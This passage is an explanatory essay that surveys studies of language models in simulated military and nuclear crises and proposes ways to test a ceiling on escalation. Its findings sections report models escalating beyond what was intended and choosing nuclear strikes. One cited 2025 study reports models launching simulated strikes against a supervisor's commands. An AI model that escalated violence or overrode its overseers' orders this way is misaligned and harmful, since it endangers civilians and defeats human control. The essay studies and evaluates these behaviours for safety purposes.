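Proportionality is even harder. The law of war forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A monitor could block any attack with more than a certain number of people near the target, if a sensor could count them. But whether three bystanders are too many depends on what the attack would achieve, so a commander would still have to set the limit.

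## Language models in simulated military crises

Commanders also have to limit how far a conflict may go, and researchers have begun testing how language models behave when they choose the next step. In these simulations, a model plays or advises a country's leader and picks from a list of actions that runs from talks to nuclear war. For a defensive system, the important question is whether the model will escalate further than the people instructing it intended when a rival pressures it. The evidence so far is incomplete, mainly because most researchers did not give the models a limit on escalation.

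*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries over 14 days, with the same model playing all eight. Every day, each country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27. Another language model then described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times from a neutral start, ten times after an invasion and ten times after a cyberattack.

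They sorted actions into six levels of severity and gave level $x$ a score of $2^x-4$. A peace offer scored −2, posturing 4, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear strike 60.

All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. In some runs the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted them. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 with no safety training.

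The action counts are more useful than the scores, because 15 acts of posturing score the same as one nuclear strike. Even the neutral start had some conflict built in, because the researchers gave some countries the goal of changing the world order and others the goal of preserving it.

### How human experts played

In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, played out a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams playing the same two-move game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

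In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But when they began with de-escalation, the models chose aggressive actions in the second move more often than expert teams that began the same way. GPT-4 did so 73% of the time and the other two models about 85%, compared with 65% for the expert teams, though the margins of error are wide.

Lamparth and colleagues came close to testing a limit when they compared runs with and without three presidential orders in the briefing. The orders, ranked by importance, were to protect American service members, minimise damage to the aircraft carrier's group, and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with the orders than without them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o didn't fire more often, but they became less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire.

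The models may have been following the first two orders at the expense of the third. Instructions to protect one's own side and to avoid escalation can conflict, so anyone who gives a defensive system both needs to know in advance which one it will follow. Wording had less effect elsewhere. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference.

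### Payne's nuclear crises

The models in those two studies are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer ones: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, an aggressor and a defender. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

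In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear weapons or higher. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne calling the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". Each model played 13 games, including one against itself. The table's percentages count that game twice, once for each side, and its win columns exclude it.

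| Model | Games at or above battlefield nuclear use | All-out nuclear war | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | none | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 game | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 2 games, both by accident | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The accidents were part of the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several battlefield strikes in the other, and the program changed both choices to all-out war.

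No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although the list of actions included eight, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action a model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Models did sometimes reduce the force they were using, and they did so 25% of the time after the other side took an action at the nuclear level.

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 most. It reached the level of nuclear use in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of the five without. Claude's average level of action hardly changed. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerously aggressive in another. That is a serious problem for a defensive system, because a rival can create a deadline just by issuing an ultimatum.

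Playing the defender doesn't seem to have restrained the models much. Payne reports that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, though 13 games per model are too few to measure the effect of the role.

### How far the rules invited escalation

The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference. In simplified form, side A's gain in a turn was

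$$k\,(e_A-e_B),$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the severity of the two sides' actions and $k$ is positive. Whatever side B did, a more severe action gained more for side A, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but a concession cost territory at once unless the rival conceded at least as much. The models did not see the severity numbers, but they could see who was gaining.

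In one scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story, because both scenarios also had deadlines. A scenario about mineral rights is better evidence for the effect of time pressure, because its text didn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still reached the level of nuclear use in both games it played with a deadline in that scenario.

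*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical forum post about Payne's study, objects that accidents could only make actions more severe. The 21 games included 46 accidents, and Payne's totals include their results. The post also points out that even the most aggressive model reached the level of nuclear use in at most 11% of its actions.

That figure is compatible with the 95%. An average game had about 31 actions, counting both sides. If each had an independent 9% chance of reaching the level of nuclear use, about 95% of games would include at least one such action. Payne's count also includes threats against cities, which rank above battlefield strikes on his scale, so it somewhat overstates nuclear use.

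### Lower rates in other tests

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use when they asked models single questions. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios, put different nuclear-armed countries in the main role, and asked eight models to choose one of five responses. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but the rate of nuclear threats ranged from 8% to 22% across models.

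GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. Jensen and colleagues' questions had no rival who responded, no second turn and no way to win. Their results are good evidence that models don't choose nuclear weapons whenever there is a crisis, but they don't show how a model would behave after ten turns of losing ground.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the options. The model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. Its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options for 24% of them.

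Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Other prompts added sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. This had a smaller effect, increasing the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

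Elbaum and Panter (2025) reduced escalation with simple changes to a model's instructions and settings. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, they rebuilt part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, Mistral 7B. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

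These improvements are easy to make and worth making. But Elbaum and Panter gave all eight countries the same instructions, so each calmer country also faced calmer rivals. The experiment can't show what one restrained country would do if another tried to provoke it.

A lower average also does not rule out extreme cases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models that found cases of models launching simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Even one such case shows that a written order can fail, though not how often it would.

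### From simulations to real forces

Models may treat a simulation as a game to be won. In one of Payne's games, Claude's written reasoning included "my role as aggressor" and a line from the scenario as reasons to press its advantage. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions had real-world consequences. They still saw escalation, but the models may still have treated the simulation as a game. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of models with experts is fairer than a comparison with real leaders would be, because human players also know they are in a game.

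There is no public evidence that any armed force has given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His 95% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI will start a nuclear war.

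A model can influence a decision without the authority to make it. Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer who asks a model for ways to deter Russia and passes them to a commander. The model then helps determine which options the commander considers. Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on such advice so heavily that they follow it with little thought, which would in effect put the model in charge. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made the final decision, but had little information beyond what the computer gave them.

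None of these studies measured how much a model's advice changes what real officials decide. The instability that Jensen and colleagues found suggests one way such advice could do harm. Asked the same question five times, DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers 42% of the time. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could often get it by asking again.

### Testing a ceiling on escalation

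Before the owners of a language model could rely on it in a crisis, they would have to state the most severe action it may take or recommend without a person's approval. "Avoid escalation" is too vague, because two assessors could disagree about whether the model had obeyed. A list of permitted actions is much easier to check. The list has to cover threats as well as attacks, since a message can escalate a crisis without anyone firing.

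An ordinary program outside the model can enforce part of the ceiling, for example by blocking launch commands, much as run-time assurance keeps a drone above a minimum height. The program can't reliably judge whether a diplomatic message will sound like a threat. The ceiling also needs a margin for accidents. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of going further than intended, the chance of at least one accident in ten such actions is about 65%.

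Testers would then need a rival that tries to push the system past its ceiling, whereas Payne's models were trying to win territory. A rival that learns from each game might try false signals, insults, ultimatums or small attacks, and keep using whatever worked. Testers should also run the same scenarios with a calm rival. If the system exceeds its ceiling much more often against the provoking rival, an adversary could exploit this.

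Such a test would take far more games than anyone has reported. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in its 13 games, but a model that did so in 21% of games would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding it in all 13. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 games without such a war. Payne's games produced about 37,000 words of reasoning each, so 3,000 games would produce roughly 110 million words, which a defence ministry could easily afford. But the result would hold only for the rivals and scenarios tested, and a cleverer rival might still succeed.

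A ceiling on escalation that holds also puts a system at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those it played against other models. The rules exaggerated the disadvantage of restraint, but a real rival that knows the ceiling could also escalate right up to it. Owners have to decide beforehand what they are willing to lose, and who takes over when the system has no useful permitted action left.

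Finally, a good result has to hold in crises that nobody used to tune the system. People who had no part in building the system should write new scenarios and keep them secret until the test. Jensen and colleagues found that models that behaved alike in a crisis often differed on arms control, so testers can't assume that restraint in one kind of decision extends to another.

The tests also have to be repeated whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in these experiments, is several versions behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so its results are weak evidence of what Astra would do.
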